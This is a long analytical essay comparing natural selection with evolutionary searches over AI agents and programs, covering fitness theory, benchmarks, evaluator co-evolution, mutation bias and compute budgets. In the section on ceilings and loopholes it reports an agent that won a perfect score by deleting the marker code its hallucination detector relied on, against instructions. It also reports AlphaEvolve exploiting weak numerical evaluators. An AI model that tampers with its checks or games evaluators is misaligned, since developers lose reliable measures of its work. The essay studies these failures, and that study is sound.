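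Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem (1930) is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and offspring copy their parents exactly. Average fitness then changes by $\mathrm{Var}(f)/\langle f\rangle$. Since a variance can't be negative, average fitness can't fall. But this simple version of the theorem requires both perfect copying and that each type's fitness stay the same.

Suppose copying is imperfect. Type T has fitness 10, but only 15% of its offspring are also T. Type F has fitness 3, and 90% of its offspring are F. The remaining offspring of both types are sterile, with fitness 0. If the population starts as half T and half F, its average fitness is 6.5 and the variance in fitness is 12.25. Selection adds 12.25/6.5 ≈ 1.9 to the average, but faulty copying subtracts 6.6, so the next generation averages only 1.8.

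From then on, the number of T organisms grows by a factor of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 per generation and the number of F organisms by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. After ten generations there are more than 350 F organisms for every T. Average fitness settles at 2.7, although the population once contained organisms with a fitness of 10.

Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". If height on a map represents fitness, T is on a narrow peak, where a small step leads to a steep drop, and F is on a low plateau. Harris gives a smooth version in which the peak and the mutations both follow bell curves. For a peak of height $f_{\max}$ in $d$ dimensions, average fitness settles at

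$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(\frac{\sqrt{r^2+4}-r}{2}\right)^{d}$$

Here $r$ is the typical mutation's size divided by the peak's width. In two dimensions, a peak of height 10 that is half as wide as a typical mutation ($r = 2$) supports an average of 1.7, while a peak of height 3 that is five times as wide as a mutation ($r = 0.2$) supports an average of 2.5. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed the effect.

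The theorem's other requirement often fails too. A tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. Once all the trees are tall, none of them gets more light than before, and each has used a lot of energy to grow its trunk. The forest as a whole may then reproduce less than it did before, even though selection favoured the fitter trees at each step.

Developers want the best agent rather than a good average, and an archive keeps the best agent even if all of that agent's children are broken, so developers don't have to accept the plateau. If the score is fixed and accurate, an archive search therefore maximizes it in a stricter sense than natural selection maximizes anything.

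### Ceilings and loopholes

A fixed benchmark also has a maximum score. Zhang and colleagues exclude any agent with a perfect score from the pool of possible parents, which makes sense for their system because the diagnosis step usually looks for a task that the parent failed. But this means that an agent can lose its chance of having children by succeeding completely, whereas no animal has to stop breeding because it has bred as well as possible.

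A benchmark's maximum score limits a search well before any agent reaches it. A score out of 60 can take only 61 values, so the record can improve at most 60 times, and two agents with the same score rank equally even if one is far more capable. Alex Iacob, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores ...". This is too strong if taken literally, because the agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the initial agent's score on Polyglot. The test limits which differences between agents can affect selection.

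The strongest models now solve more than 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main experiment. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited problems that its models often failed and found that more than half of them had faulty tests, which could reject correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes, a sign that they had seen them in training. If an evolutionary search kept raising scores beyond this level, it would increasingly select agents for guessing what faulty tests expect.

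Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result without running anything. They wanted the search to evolve an agent that didn't do this. Their code added special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. A detector then looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, as a sign that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding such imitations and one for using tools in every call to the model.

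One agent scored 1.67 by honest means, including removing invented tool calls from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of exploit was more common when the code was visible.

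Natural selection has no real counterpart to exploiting an evaluator. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in a warbler's nest exploits the warbler, but it hasn't cheated at reproduction, because its chicks still count as offspring. An exploit in an engineered search requires a gap between what the evaluator measures and what the developers want. Harris's result on deception concerns one such gap, in human evaluators' judgment, but automated tests have gaps too.

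### AlphaEvolve and 67 mathematical problems

Mathematics seems like the safest place for a fixed score because a computer can often check exactly how good an answer is. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, has had a lot of success there. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. It isn't a self-improving agent in the sense used here, because it evolves solutions to a problem rather than its own code.

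Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Most asked for a mathematical object that makes some number as large or as small as possible. In the usual setup, each evolved program searches for the object instead of writing it down directly. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick attempts.

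A program's success depends on when it appears. Methods that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, while methods that make fine adjustments do better later. Similarly, in nature, earlier organisms can change the conditions for later ones, but in AlphaEvolve the final measure of quality never changes.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems it was tested on and improved on several. For example, it showed that 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

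AlphaEvolve also found loopholes in the scoring. In the first problem the researchers attempted, the goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a very irregular function that got an impossibly high score. To see how this can happen, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If the curve is zero except for spikes of height 1 and width 0.0001 at those points, its area is 0.01, but the program's estimate is 1.

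Other weak evaluators checked a condition only at sample points when it had to hold everywhere, or relied on a cheap language model's answers. Georgiev and colleagues recommend designing evaluators carefully. For the problem with the overlapping function, they would now allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width, which leave no room for hidden spikes. On another problem, they compared a fast evaluator using rounded arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions. A mathematician can also check the final object separately, but it is much harder to check whether a coding agent is good at programming in general.

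The study reports plenty of problems where the system fell short, or needed help:

| Problem | Known result | AlphaEvolve's result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on how concentrated a function and its Fourier transform can both be (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |
| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675, proved exact | 1.5080; about 1.533 with hints |
| Closed curves that minimize a certain energy | The circle and a family of ovals, conjectured to be best | The circle only |
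| Compact sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a range (lower is better) | 2.6571 | No improvement unaided; 2.6390 after seeing code for a known construction |
| Small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of $q^2$ points | About $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ | Larger sets unaided; matched once told that this size was possible |

In the first case, the researchers suspect that their setup excluded the kind of function that works best, so the obstacle may have been the search space rather than the score. The last two cases show how much the search can depend on the information people provide. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem always got better results from AlphaEvolve than non-experts did.

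The researchers sometimes had to redesign the score. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touched each other. Counting the pairs that touched gave no credit for near misses, so they scored the distances between cylinders instead, which made the search faster and more successful. Nobody adjusts the measure of success for evolving organisms, so natural selection doesn't favour the intermediate steps towards a useful trait unless those steps help the animal reproduce.

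### When evaluators evolve too

One could reply that none of this requires the evaluator to stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, evolve the evaluators. Each candidate in their archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that judge the results, and a meta agent that can edit all of them. The search goes like this:

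1. One evaluator stays frozen for an epoch, the period between two checkpoints, and judges all the agents' work.
2. During the epoch, the search also produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. For reviewers of scientific papers, the anchor consists of real papers with their accept or reject decisions.
3. At the checkpoint, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator if it has a better anchor score. The current evaluator wins ties.
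4. After a replacement, the program erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the others, such as the results of running code against tests.

The comparison at step 3 is deliberately cautious. It scores each evaluator at the 5th percentile of a distribution based on its right and wrong verdicts, a value that the evaluator's true accuracy probably exceeds. An evaluator that got 8 out of 10 right scores about 0.53, and one that got 70 out of 100 right scores about 0.62, so the second wins.

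Erasing old scores keeps the search from combining scores that can't be compared. If a lenient reviewer accepted 30 of one agent's papers and a strict reviewer accepted 10 of another's, the totals don't show which agent writes better. The program scores old work again only when the search returns to it. Checkpoints come at doubling intervals, which limits the total repeated scoring to twice the evaluation budget.

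In one experiment without replacement, the fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the paper-writing agent's validation papers, so it could no longer help the search find a better writer. With replacement and erasure, the search kept changing its ranking of the agents. The benefit of erasure itself is less certain, because reviewers evolved with it scored 95.0% on the anchor and those evolved without it scored 92.9%, with margins of error of about 10 points.

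### Two more tasks out of 28

Iacob and colleagues report their main result on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks. They compared their system with a search that could also rewrite its meta agent but kept its evaluators fixed. The agents in both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The coder that their system evolved alongside a reviewer solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, and the coder from the fixed-evaluator search solved 75.0%.

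The two coders solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks. With so few tasks and only one run of each search, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both coders did better than the same model in a simple scaffold, which averaged 68.8%.

The evolving reviewer's judgments probably did not cause the difference either. The search used eight reviewers in turn, and each of the first seven accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests. Only the last was noticeably better at telling good changes from bad, accepting 35.0% of those that passed and 20.8% of those that failed, and it took over after the search had already produced the winning coder.

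Evolving a reviewer may also have helped by leading the meta agent to improvements that were useful for coding. The first edit in the winning lineage gave the reviewer a separate research step and the coder a new procedure for checking what a task required. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected code shared by the two roles or changed both roles.

The differences were larger for writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by the co-evolved writer and 21.8% of those by a writer evolved with a similar amount of search under a fixed reviewer. One reviewer came from the same run as the co-evolved writer, but the other three also accepted more of that writer's papers. No person judged the papers, so this is evidence that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not necessarily that it wrote better papers.

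### What still doesn't change

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can rewrite much more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the code that runs the search and records the scores stays fixed, as does the anchor, a set of examples with verdicts. People supplied the verdicts for papers, mathematical proofs and one set of code reviews. For the DeepSWE reviewer, the examples are code written by other AI models, and the benchmark's tests determine which are correct.

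With a fixed anchor, evaluator replacements must eventually stop. Suppose the anchor contains 100 equally weighted examples and the program scores every evaluator on all of them. Each replacement must get at least one more example right than its predecessor, so there can be at most 100 replacements. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that "the anchor bounds what evaluator evolution can achieve". Co-evolution therefore moves the limit from the agents' test to the evaluators' test. To continue replacing evaluators, the system would need new anchors, which people currently have to provide.

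The researchers can also add examples during a run. Reviewers that evolved without these added examples accepted AI-written papers more readily than human ones. After each replacement, Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of the new score came from accepting good human papers, a quarter from rejecting bad ones and a quarter from rejecting the collected papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and a similar share of AI-written ones, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search. The new score treats accepting any collected paper as a mistake, even if some deserved acceptance. The change corrected a real bias, but people decided what counted as a bias and in which direction to correct it.

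In another experiment, the researchers changed the tasks instead. Agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and partway through, the researchers put progressively wider obstacles in its path. When they later used the agents' rewards to train robots to jump, all five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five without. Here too the environment changed, but on a schedule the researchers wrote in advance.

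### Red Queens without an anchor

The system's name comes from a hypothesis that the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. He had found that groups of species that had survived for a long time seemed no less likely to go extinct than younger ones. He reasoned that each species has to keep adapting just to hold its place, because its competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving too. The hypothesis is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

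Biological evolution has no equivalent of the anchor, the set of correct verdicts used to test reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. A reviewer's survival depends on how well it agrees with those verdicts, and the agents' work affects its survival only if researchers add that work to the test. A parasite's fitness depends directly on its hosts, because it succeeds by infecting them.

Without a fixed standard, co-evolution needn't lead to progress. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) revived water fleas and their parasites that had been preserved for decades in layers of pond mud. They exposed the water fleas to parasites from the same layer and from earlier and later ones. Parasites from the same layer infected the most water fleas, whereas the later ones should have done so if the parasites had simply been getting better. The parasites seem to have been adapting to whichever hosts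 were common at the time.

An engineer would probably find this disappointing, since constant change without improvement wastes computing power. The anchor is meant to prevent such change, at least for the evaluators. But it also removes the freedom that made co-evolution attractive as a model for endless novelty, because no evaluator can take over just by judging in a new and interesting way.

### What remains of the hidden-objective argument

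The traits that help organisms reproduce vary with place and time. Long legs may help in one place and short legs in another, and resistance to one parasite may help now and resistance to a different one later. In the hidden-objective argument, these all count as one outcome, "whatever reproduces more", that evolution consistently favours. They can be called the same objective, but the term is then too broad to be of much use in predicting where evolution is going.

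A search has an objective, in the weakest sense, if something determines which candidates leave more descendants. Evolution has such an objective, and so does nearly any working search, including one in an artificial world without a score. This is a good reply to anyone who claims that their system has no selection at all.

Stanley and Lehman were more specifically criticizing searches that choose a result in advance and rank candidates by how close they seem to be to it. The weasel program does this, and so does a search that ranks agents by their benchmark scores. Evolution doesn't, and the survival of the flattest shows that it may not even settle on the fittest type available. The argument therefore doesn't show that a search must have the kind of objective they think hinders discovery. A developer who removes the benchmark still has to decide which programs reproduce, but the rule could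 require only that they run.

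## Blind mutation and deliberate redesign

Parent selection can act only on existing variants. In biology, new variants come from mutation and the reshuffling of parents' genes. In a self-improving agent, they come from a language model instructed to improve something. Harris builds his model around this difference, replacing random mutation with each program's own redesign probabilities. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because mutations follow patterns and a language model's attempted improvements often make things worse.

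### What "blind" means

Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation doesn't become more likely when it would be useful. A loaded die is blind in the same way. It may land on six half the time, but no more often when the player needs a six.

In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether exposure to a lethal virus causes bacteria to become resistant to it. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number. Instead, most had few or none and some had a great many.

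This pattern indicates that the mutations arose by chance while the cultures were growing, before resistance was of any use. A cell that becomes resistant ten divisions before the end of growth leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that becomes resistant one division before the end leaves two.

Blind mutations needn't be equally likely. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* warns that people often confuse "blind" with "equally likely" when they call mutations random. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) report in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* that about 54% of single-letter mutations in the bacterium *E. coli* are transitions, which swap A with G or C with T. Each letter can change into three others, and only one of those changes is a transition, so transitions would make up 33% of these mutations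 if all changes were equally likely. Harris's remark that DNA mutations have "no systematic bias" is therefore too strong, although his calculation requires only that each mutation be as likely as its reverse.

Such biases can affect what evolves. If two mutations are equally helpful but one arises twice as often, it will appear first about two times in three. The bias matters less if populations already contain the variants they need, which *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* describes as the classic view. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* reports that a site in the genome that mutates unusually often can speed up adaptation but can also keep a population from finding fitter alternatives.

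*Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* poses a more radical challenge, arguing that important genes in this small plant mutate less often. Critics have replied that errors in identifying mutations could explain the pattern. Even if the finding is right, protecting important genes from damage is different from producing the particular change an organism needs.

### From a failed task to a new tool

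Edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine arise because a model predicts they will be useful. One example is the text-replacement edit mentioned earlier, which produced agent 24 in the SWE-bench run. Many later improvements built on it. Agent 24's parent had a tool that could show part of a file but could change a file only by overwriting all of it. To fix one line in a thousand, the agent had to reproduce the other 999, and any slip could damage working code.

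The new tool came about like this:

1. After a failed attempt, the diagnosis prompt told OpenAI's o1 to list possible improvements and choose one that would have a large effect.
2. o1 proposed replacing the overwriting command with one called `str_replace`, which swaps one exact piece of text for another. If the old text was missing or appeared more than once, the tool should leave the file alone.
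3. The parent wrote the command in a copy of its own code, updated the tool's description to explain it, and added five tests.
4. The resulting child, agent 24, solved 40.5% of 200 benchmark tasks.

(The appendix by Zhang and colleagues prints o1's proposal under a different agent, apparently by mistake, but the code shows where it belongs.)

The edit changed the tool's description, the inputs it accepts, its checks on file paths and the code that alters the file. Most of these changes would have been useless or harmful on their own. Blind mutation would have had to produce them all at once by luck, or one at a time through stages that did no serious harm. A model trained on programmers' work can make them all at once because they serve one purpose.

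But o1 couldn't know in advance how well its design would work. An earlier child, agent 6, came from a proposal to solve the same problem by letting the agent edit chosen lines or words, and it scored only 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues compare the two to show how much design details matter, but the comparison isn't clean because agent 6 started from an older version of the tool that couldn't show just part of a file. Although the edits had a purpose, almost half of the children in this run could no longer edit code, so the search still needed tests to find out which edits worked.

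### How much direction helps

The most direct way to measure the value of directed changes is to replace them with random ones and keep the rest of the search the same. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) does this for a system that evolves formulas to fit data. Normally, a language model is instructed to refine a formula while keeping the useful terms. In the random version, the program replaces a randomly chosen part of the formula with a randomly generated one. Across five runs on two datasets, the formulas were more accurate when the language model made the changes.

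Giving the AI more control over the search can also reduce the number of trials. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search with fixed rules, with an agent that chose which earlier attempts to study, what to test and when to submit a new version for scoring. Both used Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a program that initially took 147,734 processor cycles. The agent set a new record with 24 of its 56 submissions (43%), and OpenEvolve did so with 12 of 363 (3%). The agent's best program took 1,350 cycles and OpenEvolve's took 2,740.

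The gap in success rates partly comes from how attempts were counted. The agent could run its own tests before submitting, so it made more attempts than the 56 it submitted. Records are also easier to set early in a search. When four agents worked together for 596 submissions, only 9% set a record, although they got the program down to 1,103 cycles.

Directed changes needn't be large. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that the most successful models in evolutionary searches were "local refiners" that reliably made small improvements on the parent, and that the size of their changes mattered less than this reliability.

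A model's tendencies can also narrow a search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models repeatedly mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain of mutations ran for 300 steps, and the researchers accepted every valid change without scoring it. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a structure that had already appeared. Most changes only swapped details, such as left for right. Random mutation did not cause comparable narrowing.

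Repeatedly asking a model for another change, with no other information, isn't a dependable source of variety. As at a mutational hotspot, some variants arise easily, which makes others less likely. A real search also gives the model a score, a history of attempts or a weakness to fix, any of which could lead it to try something new.

### What the model already knows

A model's edits get their direction from its training, hints in the prompt and the search space that people chose. People can easily credit the evolutionary search with something that one of these supplied.

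*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of a model using knowledge from its training. GPT-5 was improving a program that decides how many copies of each component of an AI model to run. Busier components need more copies, but each component must have a whole number of them. The evolved program used Hamilton's method, a rule for dividing seats in a legislature among states.

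Suppose ten copies are shared among three components that do 46%, 33% and 21% of the work. Their exact shares are 4.6, 3.3 and 2.1. Hamilton's method rounds these down to 4, 3 and 2, then gives the remaining copy to the component with the largest fraction left over, which makes 5, 3 and 2. Random changes to the code would be very unlikely to arrive at this rule, but a model trained on text about elections can apply it.

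The `str_replace` command also has a precedent. Anthropic had already published an editing tool for its models with a command of the same name and the same two inputs. The Darwin Gödel Machine found an improvement that its starting agent lacked, but it didn't invent a new kind of tool.

### Sampling without selection

If a search succeeds mostly because of the model's knowledge, it might do nearly as well without choosing parents by their scores. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on.

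Independent sampling, as used in the scaffold experiments, keeps the best of many separate attempts. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches. After the first batch, each request to the model includes three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous batch. The process starts again from scratch after ten batches. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as ancestors, though sequential sampling shows the model the scores of the three examples.

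Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have had a large effect on the results. Still, ShinkaEvolve, which has tens of adjustable settings, showed no clear advantage over a method that fits in a single file of code.

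All three methods did badly at fitting spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions. ShinkaEvolve fit 402 spheres and both simple methods fit 438, while AlphaEvolve fit 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often try to construct an answer to this problem directly instead of extending known constructions.

### Hints in the prompt

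Another of the nine problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes the best known result and a list of suggestions, such as putting larger circles near the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a prompt that described the problem but offered almost no expert advice.

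Three runs of each kind are weak evidence. If four of the six runs would have succeeded with or without hints, all three runs with hints would be among those four by chance one time in five.

The same hints made the simple methods slightly worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes, which the other methods made less often. A comparison in which each system uses its own prompt may therefore measure the effect of the hints as much as that of the search.

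More advice isn't always better, even for a single system. Cheng and colleagues found that detailed prompts help a search reach a solution quickly but lead it to explore fewer alternatives.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also prompts o1 to prefer tools that would work on any codebase and to modify an existing tool where possible instead of adding a new one. Agent 24's edit followed both suggestions.

### The search space people choose

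Changing what a search can produce had the clearest effect in these experiments. In the uncertainty inequality problem, the aim is to find a function that makes a certain measure of spread, involving both the function and its Fourier transform, as small as possible. The Fourier transform describes the function as a mixture of frequencies. AlphaEvolve and the other methods searched among functions of the form

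$$f(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \alpha_n\, H_{4n}\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x\right) e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where the $H_{4n}$ are fixed polynomials and the search chooses the numbers $\alpha_n$. Mathematicians had used $N = 3$ and reached 0.3523. With the same $N$, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then raised $N$ to 7 and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482. Searching the new space lowered the value by another 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 gained by searching the old one. None of the methods reached the best known value, 0.3102.

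They also made three other search spaces smaller, with the opposite result:

| Problem | Change to the search space | Best result before | Result after, for all three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | More adjustable terms | 0.3521 | 0.3482 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | No radius above 0.1 | 2.636 | 2.514 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | Functions with only 10 steps | 0.896 | 0.867–0.868 |
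| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | Functions with only 10 steps | 0.3809 | 0.3824 |

A restricted search does worse, as expected, but the methods also reached almost the same limit each time, so a better search algorithm would have gained little. People chose those limits. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems have "a confined form of open-endedness", because the parts of the setup that matter most are outside the search.

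The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can in principle be any Python program, but this advantage is limited in practice because the search reaches only programs that the model is likely to propose.

### Why the archive mattered more to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The archive made a large difference in the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, but the version without an archive had to keep building on its latest working agent, however bad. Independent sampling starts afresh each time, so the ablations don't necessarily conflict with the mathematical results.

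The tasks also differ in how much it helps to build on earlier improvements. Suppose a good result needs three improvements, and a model has a one in ten chance of making each of them in any program it writes. If it starts from scratch every time, it has to make all three at once, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the search can detect each improvement and build on it, making them one after another takes about 30 attempts. When a single improvement is enough, both approaches take about ten.

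A short program for packing circles may be closer to the single improvement. A coding agent, with its tools, retries and ways of comparing solutions, is closer to the three. Other results from Gideoni and colleagues fit this explanation. In machine learning competitions, where first attempts almost never ran without errors, independent sampling matched or beat a specialized evolutionary system in only two of ten cases. Sequential sampling, which can build on earlier programs, did so in six. (Both methods could repair programs that failed to run.)

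The explanation remains untested for the Darwin Gödel Machine itself, because none of the ablations generated 80 children independently from the initial agent and kept the best one. Independent sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve at designing scaffolds for competition mathematics, but a model can write such a scaffold in a single attempt.

### How blind mutation can acquire a direction

Selection among lineages can also make mutation better suited to an organism's needs. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, showed this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some of its cells make cellulose and form a mat on the surface of their broth, while others make none. The researchers required each lineage to switch repeatedly back and forth between the two types by mutation.

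The researchers ran four populations of eight lineages each. A lineage that failed to produce the required type in time went extinct, and they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Lineages that were better at producing the right mutations therefore spread.

A genetic switch evolved in one population when a copying error duplicated a sequence of seven DNA letters inside a gene that controls cellulose. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and disable the gene. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, which brings the number of extra letters to 21, a multiple of three.

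Repeated sequences also cause more copying errors, so each added copy made the next switch more likely. The mutation rate at this spot eventually rose about 10,000-fold, while the rate across the whole genome stayed the same. After these mutations began, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

Each mutation was still blind, in that a cell didn't gain or lose the sequence because it needed to change type, and could just as easily flip at the wrong time. But selection had changed which mutations were common, and the common ones were now often useful. This depended on the same two challenges returning repeatedly, so the switch wouldn't help with a new challenge.

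The result also wasn't inevitable. Two other populations evolved mutation rates more than 300 times higher across the whole genome, and the fourth died out. In the simulations in *The variability of evolvability*, the capacity to adapt also improved in some conditions but not in others.

### Evolution as learning

*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that evolution can do more than memorize recurring challenges. Genes act together as a network, and past selection shapes that network much as training shapes a neural network. For example, if the same genes control the length of an animal's left and right legs, one mutation can lengthen both, and the animal can still walk. If the legs varied separately, this would take two matching mutations. A network that reflects such a regularity can produce useful forms even in an environment new to the lineage.

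In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant mathematically modeled evolution as a restricted form of learning, in which selection responds to a variant's overall performance but not to the individual cases it got wrong. Because of this restriction, some things that are easy to learn cannot evolve efficiently.

Suppose there are 20 switches, and the task is to tell whether an even number of the switches in a hidden set are on. There are about a million possible sets, and every wrong set gives the right answer exactly half the time. A guess that is wrong about one switch scores no better than a guess that is wrong about ten, so selection can't favor guesses that are closer to the hidden set. Someone who sees the correct answer for each example can find the set with simple algebra after about 22 random examples.

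Few real tasks are this extreme, but the example shows why a failure log can be much more useful than a score. The log records what went wrong, so a model can address it in the next edit. Zhang and colleagues never ran a version without the logs, so their ablations can't show how much of the improvement depended on the logs.

Past selection can thus give biological variation a useful structure, so the contrast with self-improving AI is not simply between a random process and an informed one. The remaining difference is that a model can respond to a particular failure within one generation, using knowledge that its own lineage never had to acquire.

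### Fewer trials and borrowed knowledge

Deliberate redesign weakens the time argument most, because that argument depends on the premise that the number of trials limits what a run can achieve. One edit can contain several coordinated changes, and a model can skip many variants that blind mutation would have to try. A short run can therefore get much further than the same number of random mutations would.

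People had already done much of the work that the run avoided, though. Programmers had invented editing tools, and mathematicians had worked out which families of functions to search. The time argument still partly holds for problems where this knowledge doesn't help, because a model's proposals there may be little better than guesses.

The argument for endless innovation also becomes weaker, because evolution innovated without anyone judging in advance which changes were sensible, whereas a self-improving agent mostly tries changes that its model rates as sensible. Language models may contain enough knowledge to keep innovating indefinitely, but the evidence for that would have to come from language models, not from the history of life.

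The hidden-objective argument gets some support from AI systems, though not from biology. The simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues didn't favour high-scoring ancestors, but every request for a circle packing still specified the largest possible sum of radii. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the diagnosis prompt calls for a plan that would "improve the agent's coding ability". Even if developers chose parents at random and ignored the benchmark, the edits would still be directed toward a result that people had picked beforehand, which is an objective in the strong sense that Stanley and Lehman criticize.

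## Populations, generations and budgets

Informed edits reduce the number of trials a search needs, but evolution has had so many trials that even a large reduction might not make up the difference. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, Zhang and colleagues spent about $22,000 and two weeks on 80 agents, or $275 and four hours per agent. Most of the money probably went to testing, since giving 60 tasks to each of the roughly 41 child agents that could still edit code comes to about $14,000.

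The runs without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each, compared with $22,000 for the full system, because the ablations matched the number of iterations and not the budget. Self-improvement's 11-point advantage thus came at more than twice the cost. For $22,000, the version without self-improvement, which has a fixed editor, could have produced about 176 children instead of 80. Zhang and colleagues reply that a costlier method is preferable if it keeps improving, and the fixed-editor version's gains did taper off quickly.

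Searches are much cheaper when a computer can score a candidate in seconds. In the mathematical experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, $20 paid for 500 to 800 generations of ShinkaEvolve on one problem, over about ten hours. At that price, $22,000 would buy at least 550,000 generations. AlphaEvolve's developers reported in 2025 that their system needed only thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor FunSearch had used millions. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger studies of that year, included more than 200 evolutionary runs of 1,000 steps each.

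Biological populations are far larger than those in self-improving AI. Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe (1998) estimated that 4–6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) are alive at any time, and that 1.7 × 10³⁰ new ones form each year, or about 5 × 10²² per second.

The first of these figures is probably too high. *Size and Carbon Content of Sub-seafloor Microbial Cells at Landsort Deep* describes a later survey by Kallmeyer and colleagues that found 2.9 × 10²⁹ cells beneath the seafloor, less than a tenth of the earlier estimate. This would lower the total to about 1–3 × 10³⁰. It would hardly affect the number of new cells, because underground cells divide so rarely that they produce less than 0.2% of all new cells.

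The earth scientist Peter Crockford dates the first cells to at least 3.8 billion years ago. He and his colleagues estimate that 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ cells have lived since then. As a rough check, the production rate that Whitman and colleagues calculated would give 6 × 10³⁹ cells over 3.8 billion years.

| Process | Candidates or cells | Time or budget |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main run | 80 agents | About two weeks and $22,000 |
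| DGM-Hyperagents, paper review and robot rewards | 100 agents | About 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) |
| ShinkaEvolve, one mathematical problem | 500–800 generations | About ten hours and $20 |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands of model samples | Varies by problem |
| PACEvolve study | 1,000 steps per run | More than 200 runs |
| Prokaryotes alive now | About 1–6 × 10³⁰ | – |
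| New prokaryotes | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | One year |
| All cells that have ever lived | 10³⁹–10⁴⁰ | At least 3.8 billion years |

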